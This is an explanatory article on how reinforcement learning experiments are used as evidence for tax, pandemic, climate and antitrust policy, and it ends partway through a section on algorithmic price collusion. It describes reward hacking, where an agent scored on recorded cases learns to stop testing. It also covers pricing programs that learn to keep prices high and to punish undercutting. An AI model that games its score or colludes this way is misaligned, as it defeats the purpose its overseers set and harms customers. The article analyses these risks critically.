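# Using reinforcement learning experiments as evidence for policy

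## How a reinforcement learning experiment becomes an argument for a policy

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning that deals with series of decisions in which each choice can change the situation for the next. A program, the *agent*, tries actions, receives a numerical score for each outcome, and over many attempts shifts towards the actions that bring the highest total score. Engineers have trained game players, robots and language models this way. In most real settings, so much trial and error would be slow, expensive or dangerous, so training usually takes place in a *simulator*, a program that computes what follows from each action. Some simulators are based on detailed data, while others are *toy environments*, kept small so that agents can train quickly and the results are easier to analyse.

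Researchers have used the results of reinforcement learning experiments to argue for tax schedules, epidemic measures, rules of medical treatment, closer antitrust scrutiny and the regulation of AI. Going from "the agents in this program ended up doing X" to "a government or a hospital should do Y" is a large step, and experts disagree about when it is sound. Describing one small experiment in full makes the disagreement easier to follow.

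### A town with two levels of infection

Suppose a town's health office decides every Monday whether to leave public venues open or restrict them. The two *states* are low and high infections, and the two *actions* are opening and restricting. The *reward* for a week is local businesses' revenue minus the cost of illness, measured in the same unit. The figures are invented, and this table is the entire simulator.

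| Infections | Action | Takings | Cost of illness | Reward | Infections next week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Open | 10 | 0 | 10 | High with probability 0.2, otherwise low |
| Low | Restrict | 4 | 0 | 4 | Low |
| High | Open | 10 | 8 | 2 | High |
| High | Restrict | 4 | 6 | −2 | Low |

A *strategy* is a rule that picks an action in each state, such as "open when infections are low, restrict when they are high". *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) defines the agent's goal as choosing the strategy with the largest expected sum of rewards. If a task has no natural end, that sum could grow without limit, so researchers usually shrink later rewards by a *discount factor*, γ. With γ = 0.9, next week's reward is multiplied by 0.9 and the following week's by 0.81, so a reward of 10 every week forever, starting this week, adds up to 100. The *value* of a state under a strategy is the discounted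 total reward the agent can expect from that state onward.

The value makes RL more than a search for the best immediate payoff. When infections are high, opening the venues brings 2 this week and restricting them brings −2. An agent that considered only this week's payoff would leave the venues open, infections would stay high, and the total would be 20. If it instead restricted whenever infections were high and opened when they were low, the total from the same starting point would be about 71.5.

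Anyone who has the table can work this out on paper. An RL agent does not have it. The agent gets only the current state, the reward for the action it took and the state that followed, and must build its estimates from those. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, set out a simple way to do so. *Q-learning* keeps a running estimate, Q(s, a), of the long-run reward of taking action a in state s and choosing as well as possible afterwards. After each step the program corrects one estimate:

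Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The term in brackets is the difference between the action's value estimated from this step and the old estimate. The learning rate α sets how much of that difference each update adds to the old estimate.

Suppose that partway through training, the estimates for weeks of high infection are 41 for opening and 40 for restricting. The higher estimate for low infections is 60, and α is 0.1. The agent restricts, receives −2, and infections fall to low. The bracket is −2 + 0.9 × 60 − 40 = 12, so the new estimate for restricting is 40 + 0.1 × 12 = 41.2. Restricting now has a higher estimate than opening, so one step has reversed the agent's choice for weeks of high infection.

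The agent restricted even though opening had the higher estimate because its designers make it *explore*, or occasionally pick an action at random. Without exploration, an action that looked poor early on would never be tried again. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996) explain in *Reinforcement Learning: A Survey* that the estimates converge to the right values however the agent behaves while it gathers experience, as long as it tries every action in every state often enough and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. In the town, the estimates settle at 81.7 for opening and 77.5 for restricting when infections are low, and at 66.4 for opening and 71.5 for restricting when infections are high.

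That guarantee applies to small problems in which every state has its own entry in a table. For larger problems, researchers replace the table with a neural network or some other approximation. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, notes that the general guarantees then no longer hold, and that an algorithm can settle on a poor strategy without any sign that it has.

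The proof for a single learner in a fixed environment no longer applies when several agents learn at once. Suppose a second town, with its own agent, is next to the first, and commuters carry infection between them. The chance that infections rise in one town now depends on what the other town's agent does, and that agent is still changing its strategy, so each agent faces a changing environment. *Constructing Axes for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, an early essay from the newsletter Interconnects, lists this among the known difficulties of multi-agent RL, along with the lack of a single goal by which to judge the whole system. This interaction also interests economists, because it may produce a pattern that nobody programmed, such as each agent leaving the restrictions to the other.

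### Two senses of "policy"

RL papers call the agent's strategy its "policy", while economists and civil servants use the word for things like a tax schedule or a licensing rule. Rawat points out that "policy evaluation" is ambiguous in the same way. In economics it means studying how people respond when a rule changes, whereas in RL it means computing the expected reward of a strategy, usually with everything around the agent held fixed. A finance ministry official who sees "policy evaluation" in an RL paper could easily suppose that the researchers had allowed for taxpayers' reactions when they had not.

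Below, *policy* means only a rule or decision of a government, regulator, hospital or company, and *strategy* means the rule by which an RL agent picks its actions. "Restrict when infections are high" is a strategy when an agent uses it in a simulator, and it becomes a policy if a council adopts it.

### Design, warning, explanation

People draw on RL results for policy in three ways, and the town can illustrate all of them.

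The most direct way to use an experiment is **design**, in which the council puts the rule that the agent learned into force. The best-known proposal comes from a simulated economy in which one agent sets the tax rates and the others work and pay. A weaker version borrows only the method. Jiang (2025), in *The Two Roles of Simulators in RL*, distinguishes a "digital twin", a near-exact replica whose trained strategy goes straight into use, from a "vibe simulator", a rough sandbox for checking that the whole procedure of data collection, training and evaluation works. The strategy trained in a vibe simulator is discarded, and the one meant for use is learned later from real data. Jiang doubts that digital twins are always feasible where human psychology or biology is involved, as it is in many government and hospital decisions. A paper that reports a strategy from a vibe simulator as if it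 came from a digital twin therefore claims much more than its evidence supports.

A result can also serve as a **warning**. Suppose the health office's agent also controls how many tests the town carries out, and its reward is based on recorded cases instead of actual illness. It may well learn to stop testing. Nobody would adopt that rule, but the experiment matters because an AI system in actual use, with a similar score to maximise, might do the same. RL researchers call this *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score in a way that defeats the score's purpose. Simulated sellers that learned to keep prices above the competitive level have served as a similar warning to antitrust authorities.

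The remaining use is **explanation**, where the agents stand in for people or firms. If the agents representing two neighbouring towns each learn to rely on the other to impose restrictions, a researcher may propose that real councils reach the same impasse by trial and error, and that a joint authority would end it. There is some precedent for this in macroeconomics, which, as Rawat recounts, has for decades modelled people who revise their expectations as data arrive, using mathematics close to that of RL. He also cautions that "learning" in RL is mostly computation. Agents that start with no knowledge may need millions of attempts to learn what an animal picks up quickly, so even if agents end up behaving like people, that does not show that they learned the behaviour in the same way.

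### What the argument has to establish

Whichever way someone uses the result, the argument runs through six claims.

1. **The result is reliable in its own environment.** It should survive a change of random numbers and of settings such as the learning rate. This is not a formality. Rawat describes RL experiments as brittle, with small choices of implementation deciding whether an algorithm converges at all. In the town, one run with too little exploration can end in "always restrict".

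2. **Researchers have identified its cause correctly.** A reader who sees "always restrict" may conclude that the disease is dangerous enough to warrant it. In fact the agent may have opened the venues twice, met a rise in infections both times by bad luck, and never tried again. The check is to alter one feature and rerun. If the pattern disappears with more exploration, the disease was not the reason for it.

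3. **The simulator resembles the target where it matters.** The *target* is the real setting in which the policy would apply. In the table, a week of restrictions always brings infections down. If restrictions worked in only half of the weeks, the agent's strategy would still be the best one. Below a success rate of about 16% it would be better never to restrict. So an error between 100% and 50% leaves the advice intact, while one between 20% and 10% turns it round. Some targets are easier to get right than others: the Interconnects essay contrasts power grids, whose physics engineers know well, with the human body, where far less is known.

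4. **The simulated agents resemble the real ones.** The town's residents exist only as entries in a table, and they obey every order. Real residents tire of restrictions. Where the real decision-maker is itself an AI system, that system may run on a different algorithm. It may also go on learning after its release, as did a hotel pricing system that Rawat describes, while the simulated agent's strategy stayed frozen.

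5. **The reward measures what the policy is for.** Cut the cost of illness in the table to a fifth, and the best strategy is never to restrict. No amount of training can tell the council whether that weighting is right. Rawat draws the contrast with economics, where analysts try to recover what people want from the choices they make; in RL somebody writes the reward down beforehand.

6. **Someone can carry out the rule.** The agent receives the true level of infection every Monday. A health office works from tests that may be ten days old, and it may have to give notice before it closes anything.

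Design depends on all six, but most on the simulator, the reward and the practicability of the rule, because the council will use the exact rule the experiment produced. If the policy works by changing how people behave, the simulated agents' likeness to real people matters just as much. Knowledge of the cause matters a little less, since a rule can work without anyone knowing why. But once conditions change, a council that does not know why its rule worked cannot tell whether it will still work.

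When an experiment is used to warn of misconduct rather than to recommend a strategy, the relative importance of these considerations is nearly reversed. The simulator can be crude, provided that the feature that produced the misconduct is also present in the real system. The warning then depends on whether that feature has been correctly identified and whether deployed systems learn in a similar enough way. Nobody proposes to carry out the learned strategy, and a badly chosen reward is often what the experiment is meant to study. A ban or a duty to audit adopted in response to the warning is itself a policy, and the experiment does not show that it would work.

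An explanation depends on whether it identifies the right cause and how closely the agents resemble people. The requirement for the reward also changes, because it must now match the goals that real councils or firms pursue, even if those goals are misguided.

### Internal and external validity

Experimenters in psychology and economics have long sorted such worries under two headings. *Internal validity* is whether an experiment supports its conclusions about its own setup, and it covers the first two claims on the list. *External validity* is whether the finding holds outside that setup, and it covers the likeness of the simulator and of the agents. A result that also holds in the target is said to *transfer*. Few laboratories can match simulated experiments on internal validity, because the researcher controls every part of the simulated world and can rerun it a million times at little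 expense, but the reruns add no information about the target.

Nagatsu and Favereau (2019), in *Two strands of field experiments in economics*, argue that "external validity" mixes up two problems. One is that a setting may be artificial. A laboratory game about trust may change how people trust, and so fail to measure the trust they show in ordinary life. The other is that a setting may be real but unrepresentative. In their example, deworming reduced absence from school in a field experiment in Kenya, but the same programme might fail in India if pupils there miss school because of anaemia and need iron instead.

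An RL experiment can have either fault, or both. The two-state town is artificial because no disease has only two levels. A simulator fitted closely to the records of one real town would be much better, but its recommendations could still be wrong for a second town where half the residents commute. This is the fault in the deworming case, and more realism about the first town would not fix it. Data from the second town would help, as would enough knowledge of the mechanism to tell whether commuting matters. To reduce artificiality, experimenters can often restore features of the real setting one at a time and check whether the result persists, although Nagatsu and Favereau warn that this does not help where the experiment has altered the phenomenon itself.

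There are four current views on how much of this someone must establish before acting on a result. The most hopeful is that simulated societies are a proper place to design policies, because a government can try thousands of rules there that it could never try on its citizens. The second is that a toy result can justify a warning even when it can't support a design, because it is easier to show that something can happen than to predict how often it will. Sceptics hold the third view, that a result describes only its own experiment until somebody shows that it applies more widely. The fourth is that a recommendation needs data from the place where it will apply, however good the simulator is.

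## The view that simulated societies can be used to design policy

A finance ministry can't put half the country on one income tax and half on another to see which works better. Its records cover only the taxes it has levied, and economic theory gives exact answers only for economies much simpler than the real one. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) propose testing taxes in a simulated economy instead. A researcher specifies what the people in the economy can do and what they want. RL agents learn to do well under whatever taxes they face, and another agent, the *planner*, searches for the taxes that produce the best overall result. The search can cover billions of designs.

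Besides being fast, simulations with RL agents can expose loopholes that a ministry would often learn of only after real taxpayers had found them and the law had passed. Older simulations mostly had people follow hand-written rules, so the simulated people avoided taxes only in ways the programmer had already thought of. RL agents rewarded for the money they keep can find strategies that nobody wrote down, and the planner has to find taxes that work despite them.

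### Workers, houses and seven tax brackets

Zheng and colleagues call their simulated economy Gather-Trade-Build. Four workers, or ten in the larger runs, live on a grid where wood and stone reappear at random. A worker can walk, pick up materials, trade them for coins, or use one unit of wood and one of stone to build a house. A house earns its builder between 10 and 30 coins, depending on a building skill that differs between workers and stays fixed during a run. Each step or pickup takes 0.21 units of labour, each trade takes 0.05 and each house takes 2.1.

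A worker's utility is the value of its coins minus the total labour it has spent so far. Each extra coin adds less value than the last, so one more coin is worth nearly three times as much to a worker with 10 coins as to one with 1,000.

A run lasts ten tax years of 100 steps each. At the start of each year the planner sets a marginal tax rate for each of seven income brackets, from 0% to 100% in increments of 5 percentage points. Each rate applies only to the part of a worker's income that falls within its bracket. At the end of the year the program collects the tax and divides it equally among all the workers. The planner observes prices, incomes and possessions but not skills, much as a real tax office knows what people earn but not what they could have earned.

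The planner also needs a reward, and Zheng and colleagues tried two. One multiplies *productivity*, the sum of all incomes, by *equality*, a number that is 1 when everybody has the same and 0 when one worker has everything. The other, which they call utilitarian, adds up the workers' utilities, each weighted in inverse proportion to income, so the poor count for more.

Training the workers and the planner at once is difficult because each keeps changing the other's environment. For example, the planner may judge a new tax by how workers behave before they have adjusted to it, so a ruinous rate can look harmless. Zheng and colleagues staged the training to address this. They left out taxes for the first 50 million steps and phased in the penalty for labour gradually, because a beginner who is penalised for every move and earns nothing tends to learn to stand still. They then trained with taxes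 for another billion steps. At first the planner chose rates almost at random, under a low ceiling that rose over time, so that the workers learned to respond to many different rates before the planner began to optimise in earnest.

Several features of real economies appeared without anyone programming them. Workers with little building skill gathered materials and sold them, while skilled workers bought materials and built. Higher taxes brought more equality and less output. High earners learned to earn a lot in some years and little in others, which cut their total tax by moving more of their income into brackets with low rates. They did this under the planner's taxes but not under a schedule modelled on the US federal one, whose rates rise steadily with income.

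### The gain over the Saez formula

Zheng and colleagues compared the planner's taxes with no tax at all, with a stylised version of the 2018 US schedule, and with a formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001. The formula gives the best marginal rate at income z as

τ(z) = (1 − G(z)) / (1 − G(z) + a(z) · e(z))

G(z) is the weight society places on an extra coin for people who earn more than z, relative to an extra coin for the average person. a(z) is large when many people earn about z and few earn more. A higher rate at z discourages people who earn about z and collects money from everyone above them, so a large a(z) is a reason for a low rate. The *elasticity* e(z) is the percentage by which income rises when people keep 1% more of each extra coin.

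The tax rate from Saez's formula depends heavily on the elasticity. With G at 0.2 and a at 2, both invented for illustration, an elasticity of 0.87 gives a tax rate of 31%, and an elasticity of 3 gives 12%. In the simulated economy, Zheng and colleagues got about 0.87 when they estimated the elasticity in the usual way, by comparing incomes under different flat taxes. They got about 3 when they tried a range of values in the formula and kept whichever produced the most welfare. They attribute much of the gap to trade. When the best builder was taxed at a higher rate, that worker bought less wood and stone, prices fell, and the gatherers lost income although the higher rate never applied to them. Saez's formula leaves out this effect because it treats each person's response as separate from everyone else's.

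They used the better elasticity for the formula in the comparison, so a poor estimate does not explain why it did worse. With four workers, the planner scored 8% higher than the formula on the utilitarian measure and 12% higher on equality times productivity. With ten workers, on a larger map, the gains were 2% and 8.6%. An earlier paper by Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020), also called *The AI Economist*, reported a 16% gain on the trade-off between equality and productivity, and a trial with paid human players.

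These gains are real within the simulation, but they are measured against a formula that Saez derived for an economy without trade or successive tax years. None of the three policies used for comparison was a set of bracket rates tuned by ordinary search in the same simulation. The experiment therefore shows that optimising taxes for a specific economy improves results, but it shows much less about whether reinforcement learning is the best way to optimise them.

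The tax schedules are hard to interpret. In the main four-worker world, the highest rates fell on incomes between 39 and 160 coins, and the lowest fell just below and just above that range. In another layout, where water cut the map in two, the rates depended on which workers started on the half with more resources. Zheng and colleagues write that they cannot give an intuitive explanation of these schedules, and they take the differences between maps as evidence that the method adapts. A ministry could instead see those differences as a weakness, since a schedule that changes with the position of a river will probably change with many other details that no simulator gets right. Rawat calls the result "suggestive rather than decisive", because the ranking depends on how welfare is measured and on leaving out responses that the simulated workers could not make.

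### What the check against a known answer establishes

Nobody knows the best possible tax for Gather-Trade-Build, so Zheng and colleagues first tested the planner on a simpler problem with a known solution. A hundred workers, each with a fixed hourly wage, choose once how many hours to work. They do not trade, so Saez's assumptions hold and his formula gives the optimum. The planner's tax rates were very similar to the formula's, with no statistically significant difference in welfare, and both did much better than no tax or the US schedule.

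This is good evidence that the training works. The two levels of learners found the right answer without being given the formula, when they might never have settled or might have settled on a poor answer. It is weaker evidence about the larger world, which has far more states and actions and no known answer to check the results against.

Saez's rates are the best for a model of an economy, and the planner found them because it used the same model. The check therefore doesn't show whether real people behave like the simulated ones. If real people choose their working hours differently, both the formula and the planner will give the wrong rates.

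### A simulator fitted to the pandemic

An obvious answer to doubts about simulated economies of wood and stone is to fit the simulator to data. *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (Trott, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2021) does this for COVID-19 in the United States. The agents are the governments of the 50 states and Washington, D.C., and the planner is the federal government. Each state picks one of ten levels of restriction and can change it at most once every 28 days. The federal government sets a direct payment to residents, from nothing to about $55 per person per day, and revises it every 90 days.

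The simulator links these levers to deaths and unemployment. In each state's epidemic model, the rate of transmission depends on how strict the rules were 29 days earlier, and a separate equation predicts unemployment from past changes in the restrictions. Trott and colleagues fitted both to 2020 records of state restrictions, deaths and unemployment. They then checked the predictions against data from the first four months of 2021, which they had not used for fitting. The simulator accounted for 54% of the variance in unemployment and 35% of the variance in deaths.

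Each government's reward is

F = α · H + (1 − α) · E

where H is a health index based on deaths, E is an index of economic output, and α is the weight on health. Both indices run from 0 to 1 between the results of staying fully open and closing fully. To choose α, Trott and colleagues worked backwards. They assumed that the real governments had done as well as they could by their own standards, and looked for the weight that would make the actual restrictions the best choice.

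The learned rules restricted activity more at the start of the pandemic and relaxed sooner. In the simulator, they led to considerably fewer deaths and higher unemployment on average. The federal score was 4.7% higher than under the real policies, and 33 of the 51 state-level scores also rose. The gain persisted under most of the errors that Trott and colleagues deliberately introduced into the simulator. They also kept the rules simple enough that readers can see from the weights, for instance, that restrictions tighten as infections rise and loosen as people recover or get vaccinated.

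The paper acknowledges that the comparison favors the learned rules in one respect. The simulated governments start in March 2020, but they were trained in a simulator fitted to that whole year, so they began with knowledge that no governor had. The simulator also leaves out infection across state lines, and a given level of restriction always has the same effect, even when people have grown tired of it.

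Trott and colleagues call the work a proof of concept and state that they do not endorse using the learned rules for actual policymaking. Zheng and colleagues similarly describe their taxes as a first step and not ready to implement. These two groups have done the most to develop this view, and they are recommending a method of designing policy. A reader who cites one of their tax schedules or lockdown rules as advice goes further than they do.

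### Climate models, small and large

*Can Reinforcement Learning support policy makers?* (Wolf, Shawe-Taylor and colleagues, 2023) uses RL more to explore a model than to obtain a recommendation. The model is a very small *integrated assessment model*, a type that joins the economy to the climate. It has three quantities: excess carbon in the atmosphere, economic output, and society's stock of knowledge about renewable energy. Left alone, the system moves towards either a bad end state, where output stagnates and atmospheric carbon is high, or a good one, where output and renewable knowledge grow forever.

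Each year the agent can do nothing, halve the cost of renewables relative to fossil fuels, halve economic growth, or do both at once. Wolf and colleagues trained four RL algorithms with three rewards. The first reward grows with the distance from dangerous limits. The second is the same but shrinks whenever the agent intervenes. The third is 1 for reaching the good state and −1 for crossing a limit.

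The strategies varied a good deal with the algorithm and the reward. In all the successful runs of DQN, an algorithm that learned steadily under all three rewards, the agent took strong measures early, mostly the combination of cheap renewables and slower growth, even when the reward penalised it for acting. Early action helps because, under the simulation's equations, output grows exponentially as long as carbon is low, energy demand grows with it, and fossil fuels supply whatever renewables can't, so a delay leaves a larger economy to convert. From some starting points, no trained agent reached the good state.

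The benefit of acting early is a more solid finding than any single learned strategy, because it held when the reward changed and a reader can trace it to the equations. It is still a finding about only three equations, and Wolf and colleagues describe its implications as modest. They propose using RL to debug and analyse climate models, which requires much less of the simulator than designing a carbon tax would.

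Rawat describes one of the larger climate models that followed, RICE-N, in which each agent is a region that trades, sets tariffs and negotiates over emission cuts. In the configurations tested, a club whose members agree on a minimum cut and put tariffs on outsiders stays together without a central authority. RICE-N's developers caution that a uniform tariff could amount to a carbon tax on poorer regions.

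### Bigger populations and language-model citizens

Tax simulations have also become larger. TaxAI, another system in Rawat's survey, has up to 10,000 households and uses US data. In a later study in the same environment, the learned tax schedule reportedly produced GDP per head four times as high as under Saez's optimum and nineteen times as high as under the 2022 US schedule. No plausible change to tax brackets would multiply American incomes by nineteen, so the simulated economy almost certainly responds to taxes in some way that the real one does not, even though its designers calibrated it to real data.

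Hinterlang and Taenzer (2024) provide a more reassuring check, again according to Rawat. They trained a simulated central bank on a model fitted to US data from 1987 to 2007, and the interest-rate rule it learned reduced the bank's measure of loss by more than 35% compared with standard rules. They then tested their learned rules in eleven other models of the economy, where inflation and output also fluctuated less than under the standard rules. This makes it less likely that the rules exploit a quirk of one simulator, but it doesn't rule out an error that all the models share.

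The newest simulations replace the workers with language models. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) simulates up to a hundred workers using copies of one language model, each with a written biography. One is a 32-year-old entrepreneur who works over 60 hours a week and feels that higher taxes punish success. The workers choose their hours, and another copy of the model sets the taxes. No copy's network changes during the simulation. The program adds past choices and their results to the text each copy receives, and the copies adjust their answers.

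Karten and colleagues offer several kinds of validation. Their simulated income distribution fits US survey data from 2023, but this fit is nearly guaranteed because they drew the workers' skills from a curve fitted to the same survey. The planner reaches about 90% of the best welfare attainable in the simulation. They also compare its taxes with Saez's formula and the 2024 US rates, using the simulated workers as taxpayers. They claim an improvement on Saez in the abstract but similar welfare in the introduction. *TaxAgent* (2025), another simulation in which a language model sets the taxes, reports the best social outcome of four systems, including Saez's. A stronger test would be whether simulated workers change their hours in response to a real tax reform as the real workers did, which a good fit to one year's income distribution can't show.

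### Do simulated economies escape the Lucas critique?

In the 1970s the economist Robert Lucas argued that patterns in past data are a poor guide to the effects of new policies, because people formed their habits under the old rules and will change them when the rules change. Suppose tax records show that high earners report much the same income every year. A ministry might use that pattern to predict the revenue from a new tax with low rates at the top. But the steady incomes were a response to the old tax, and under the new one high earners may owe less if they earn a great deal in one year and little in the next.

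Zheng and colleagues state that their framework does not suffer from the Lucas critique, because the workers adapt along with the taxes. This claim has some merit, since the planner in Gather-Trade-Build took into account the bunching of income, the kind of response that the ministry would have missed. Lucas proposed a similar remedy, which was to build the model from what policy leaves unchanged, such as people's tastes and the available technology, and derive people's behaviour anew for each policy.

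The remedy works only if the tastes and technology in the model are right, and in these simulations the designers chose them. In the one-step economy, the unpleasantness of work rises with hours to the power of 3.5, which implies that when workers keep 1% less of each extra coin, they earn about 0.4% less. An exponent of 2 would have made the drop 1% and the best tax rates lower. The workers adapt perfectly, but the exponent determines how strongly they adapt. For Gather-Trade-Build, Zheng and colleagues adjusted skills and labour costs until the incomes roughly matched the shape of the US distribution in 2018. Many combinations of tastes and skills could produce that shape under one tax and then produce different results under another, so a version of Lucas's problem remains: a model that fits the data under current taxes may still mispredict the effects of new ones.

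The designers also chose the 50 actions available to workers in Gather-Trade-Build. Workers can shift income between years because the simulation has tax years, but they can't hide income, move abroad, retire or train for a better job. If real people would respond mainly in one of these ways, training the simulated workers for longer won't reveal it. The claim in the abstract of the 2020 version that the approach uses no economic modelling assumptions is therefore too strong.

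The pandemic simulator is more exposed to the Lucas critique. Trott and colleagues cite the critique as a weakness of other methods, yet only the governments in their simulation learn. The residents' behavior is represented by two fitted lines, one relating restrictions to infections and the other relating restrictions to unemployment, both estimated under the policies of 2020. The simulator recommends earlier and stricter rules, but if such rules had changed how willingly people complied, its predictions for them would have been wrong. Karten and colleagues say that letting simulated workers vote for a new planner mitigates the critique, since the rules can then evolve with the economy. But Lucas was concerned with how people behave once a rule changes, and a better way of choosing rules does not make the simulated response to them more accurate.

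### The value judgement in the reward

Even with a perfect simulator, its designers would have to choose how much weight to give equality. In a simple example, two workers earn 20 and 80 coins when there is no tax. Each percentage point of tax reduces both workers' earnings by 1% of their untaxed level, and the government shares the revenue equally between them. The planner maximises total income × equality^k, where equality for two people is 1 minus the gap between their final incomes divided by the total. Here k is the weight on equality, and k = 1 gives the product that Zheng and colleagues used.

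| Weight on equality (k) | Best tax rate | Total income | Poorer worker ends with | Richer worker ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| 1 | 17% | 83.3 | 20.8 | 62.5 |
| 2 | 44% | 55.6 | 18.5 | 37.0 |
| 3 | 58% | 41.7 | 15.6 | 26.0 |

The economy and the way people respond to taxes are the same in every row. Only the weight differs, and the "optimal" rate ranges from 0% to 58%. With a weight of 2, even the poorer worker ends up with fewer coins than under no tax. Some people would accept that to narrow the gap, and others would call it absurd. The formula also leaves out the hours that both workers gain when they work less. The product in *The AI Economist* has the same omission, because it includes coins but not effort.

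Results in the published experiments also depend on the chosen objective. In Gather-Trade-Build, Saez's formula always beat the US tax schedule on the utilitarian measure, but often lost to it on equality times productivity. The pandemic results varied much more. With the weights inferred from real policy, the simulated federal government paid out $35 billion on average, compared with $630 billion in reality. When Trott and colleagues quadrupled the weight on health relative to the economy in the federal reward, the payments rose to $4.4 trillion.

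This is partly because of how they defined that reward. It counts a payment as income for the state that receives it, then subtracts the cost of borrowing the money, which is at least as large. A payment can therefore raise the federal reward only if it leads states to restrict more. The reward places no value on relief itself for a household that has lost its income. The figure of $35 billion depends heavily on what the designers left out of the reward, so it doesn't show on its own that the real payments were wasteful.

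Supporters can fairly reply that a written reward at least lets people inspect the judgement behind it, which most budgets don't. They can also retrain the planner with any other weight. Trott and colleagues say that in real use, people would first have to specify their priorities instead of inferring them from past policy. Rawat describes JUSTICE, a climate simulation whose developers trained it with a hundred different weightings of global temperature against economic output and kept every result that no other result beat on both measures. A government using it would get a range of options and have to choose the weighting itself.

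## The view that a toy result can justify a warning

A regulator deciding whether to look into a new kind of harm needs much less from a simulator than a ministry designing a tax does. If officials have ignored the harm because they thought it could not happen, a simple experiment in which it does happen gives them a reason to reconsider.

The best-developed example is price fixing. US law has tried for well over a century to keep prices fair by banning secret deals between sellers (Quanta Magazine, *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices*, 2025). Antitrust authorities are more lenient towards *tacit collusion*, in which firms keep prices high without agreeing to, partly because they think people can rarely manage it. It might be easier for pricing programs that learn by trial and error. *Algorithmic Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) reports that some scholars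 thought collusion between such programs was inevitable, while others thought existing law could deal with the few cases that had come up.

### Two sellers and fifteen prices

To find out whether learning programs could collude without instructions, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated a market with two firms. Each firm sells one product, which costs 1 to make, and both firms set their prices at the same moment in every period. The share of customers who buy from firm 1 is

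share₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [ e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1 ]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two prices, 2 is the quality of each product, and the final 1 stands for the option of buying neither. The 0.25 reflects how different the products seem to customers, and if it were smaller, a price cut would win more customers. Economists call this *logit* demand and often use it to model real industries. A firm's reward is its share multiplied by the difference between its price and its cost.

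If each firm charges its most profitable price given the other's price, each charges about 1.47 and earns 0.2229 per period. This is the competitive outcome of a single round, and any higher price is *supracompetitive*. If the firms instead maximised their joint profit, as a monopolist would, each would charge about 1.92 and earn 0.3375. About 27% of customers would then buy nothing, compared with 6% at the competitive price.

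The two programs chose from 15 evenly spaced prices between 1.43 and 1.97. Both used Q-learning with a discount factor of 0.95 and remembered only the two prices from the previous period. That gives 15 × 15 = 225 states and 3,375 estimates for each program to learn. Neither program was given the demand formula, and they could communicate only through their prices. Each program's only objective was to maximise its own profit.

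At first both programs picked prices at random. The chance of a random pick in period t was e^(−βt), so a larger β made exploration fade faster. Calvano and colleagues combined 100 values of β with 100 learning rates between 0.025 and 0.25, and ran 1,000 sessions for each combination. A session ended once neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods, and nearly all sessions reached that point. For closer study they used a learning rate of 0.15 and a β of 0.000004. With that β, a program still picks at random about two-thirds of the time after 100,000 periods, and about 2% of the time after a million.

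### Measuring the gain over competition

To compare results across markets, Calvano and colleagues placed profits on a scale from competition to monopoly. The *profit gain* is

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A gain of 0 means the firms earn what they would under competition, and a gain of 1 means they earn as much as a monopolist could. In the two-firm market, each firm's profit per period is 0.2229 at the competitive benchmark and 0.3375 at the monopoly benchmark, a difference of 0.1146. A profit gain of 80% therefore means each firm earns 0.2229 + 0.8 × 0.1146, or about 0.315 per period.

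Across all combinations of learning rate and β, the average profit gain was between 70% and 90%. It was 85% for the settings chosen for closer study. With those settings, the programs settled on one shared price in 28% of sessions and on two different but constant prices in another 37%. In the rest, prices moved in a repeating cycle, usually of two periods.

High prices alone do not prove collusion, which to economists means that firms avoid undercutting each other because they expect to be punished for it. A program might also charge a high price because it never learned that undercutting is profitable. Calvano and colleagues point to an earlier experiment in which programs also raised prices even though they had no memory and so could not punish undercutting. The reason for the high prices matters to a regulator because firms would probably soon replace a program that was missing easy profits.

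Calvano and colleagues therefore tested whether the high prices depended on the ability to punish. When they removed the programs' memory, most of the profit gain disappeared. The gain also fell when they reduced the weight given to future profits, reaching 16% at a discount factor of 0.35. Most of that 16% could come from the price grid, since rounding the competitive price up to the next available one gives a gain of about 12%. At still lower discount factors the gain rose slightly, which economic theory doesn't predict. Calvano and colleagues suspect the change in discount factor had also disrupted learning.

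### The forced price cut

The most direct evidence of punishment came after the programs had finished learning. Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single period, then let both programs resume their learned strategies.

The most common shared price was about 1.78, at which each firm earns about 0.322 per period. Each firm had an incentive to undercut the other, because by the demand formula, cutting its price to 1.62 for one period would raise its profit by about 10%, to 0.354, and reduce its rival's to 0.238.

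When one program was forced to cut its price from 1.78, its rival lowered its own price by about 13% on average, to roughly 1.54. In the next period, the program that had cut its price charged slightly more than its rival but still less than 1.78, as if it expected the retaliation. The two prices then rose gradually, and in most cases they returned to their old level after five to seven periods.

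The forced cut lowered the total discounted profits of the program that made it by 3% to 4%. With a profit of 0.322 per period and a discount factor of 0.95, the total is about 6.4, so a 3% loss is about 0.19, roughly six times what the cut to 1.62 would gain in its first period. Across the settings chosen for closer study, more than 95% of forced cuts were unprofitable.

Calvano and colleagues take this as evidence that the threat of a price war keeps prices high. When they forced a small price cut, both programs went on to charge even less than the imposed price. This makes sense as punishment and is hard to explain as prices drifting back to a resting point after a disturbance, an alternative the researchers considered. Combinations of settings with harsher retaliation also tended to have larger profit gains, with a correlation of 0.76. Other economists have since attributed similar results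 to poor exploration, but this experiment provides considerably stronger evidence of learned retaliation than high prices alone would.

### Changes to the market and the problem of time

Next, Calvano and colleagues changed the market one feature at a time to see whether the high prices depended on its simplicity.

| Market | Average profit gain |
|---|---|
| Two identical firms, 15 prices | 85% |
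| Three firms | 64% |
| Four firms | 56% |
| One firm's cost is a quarter of the other's | 71% |
| Small random changes in demand | 80% |
| Larger random changes in demand | 70% |
| 100 prices | 70% |
| A firm enters and leaves at random | Below 60% |

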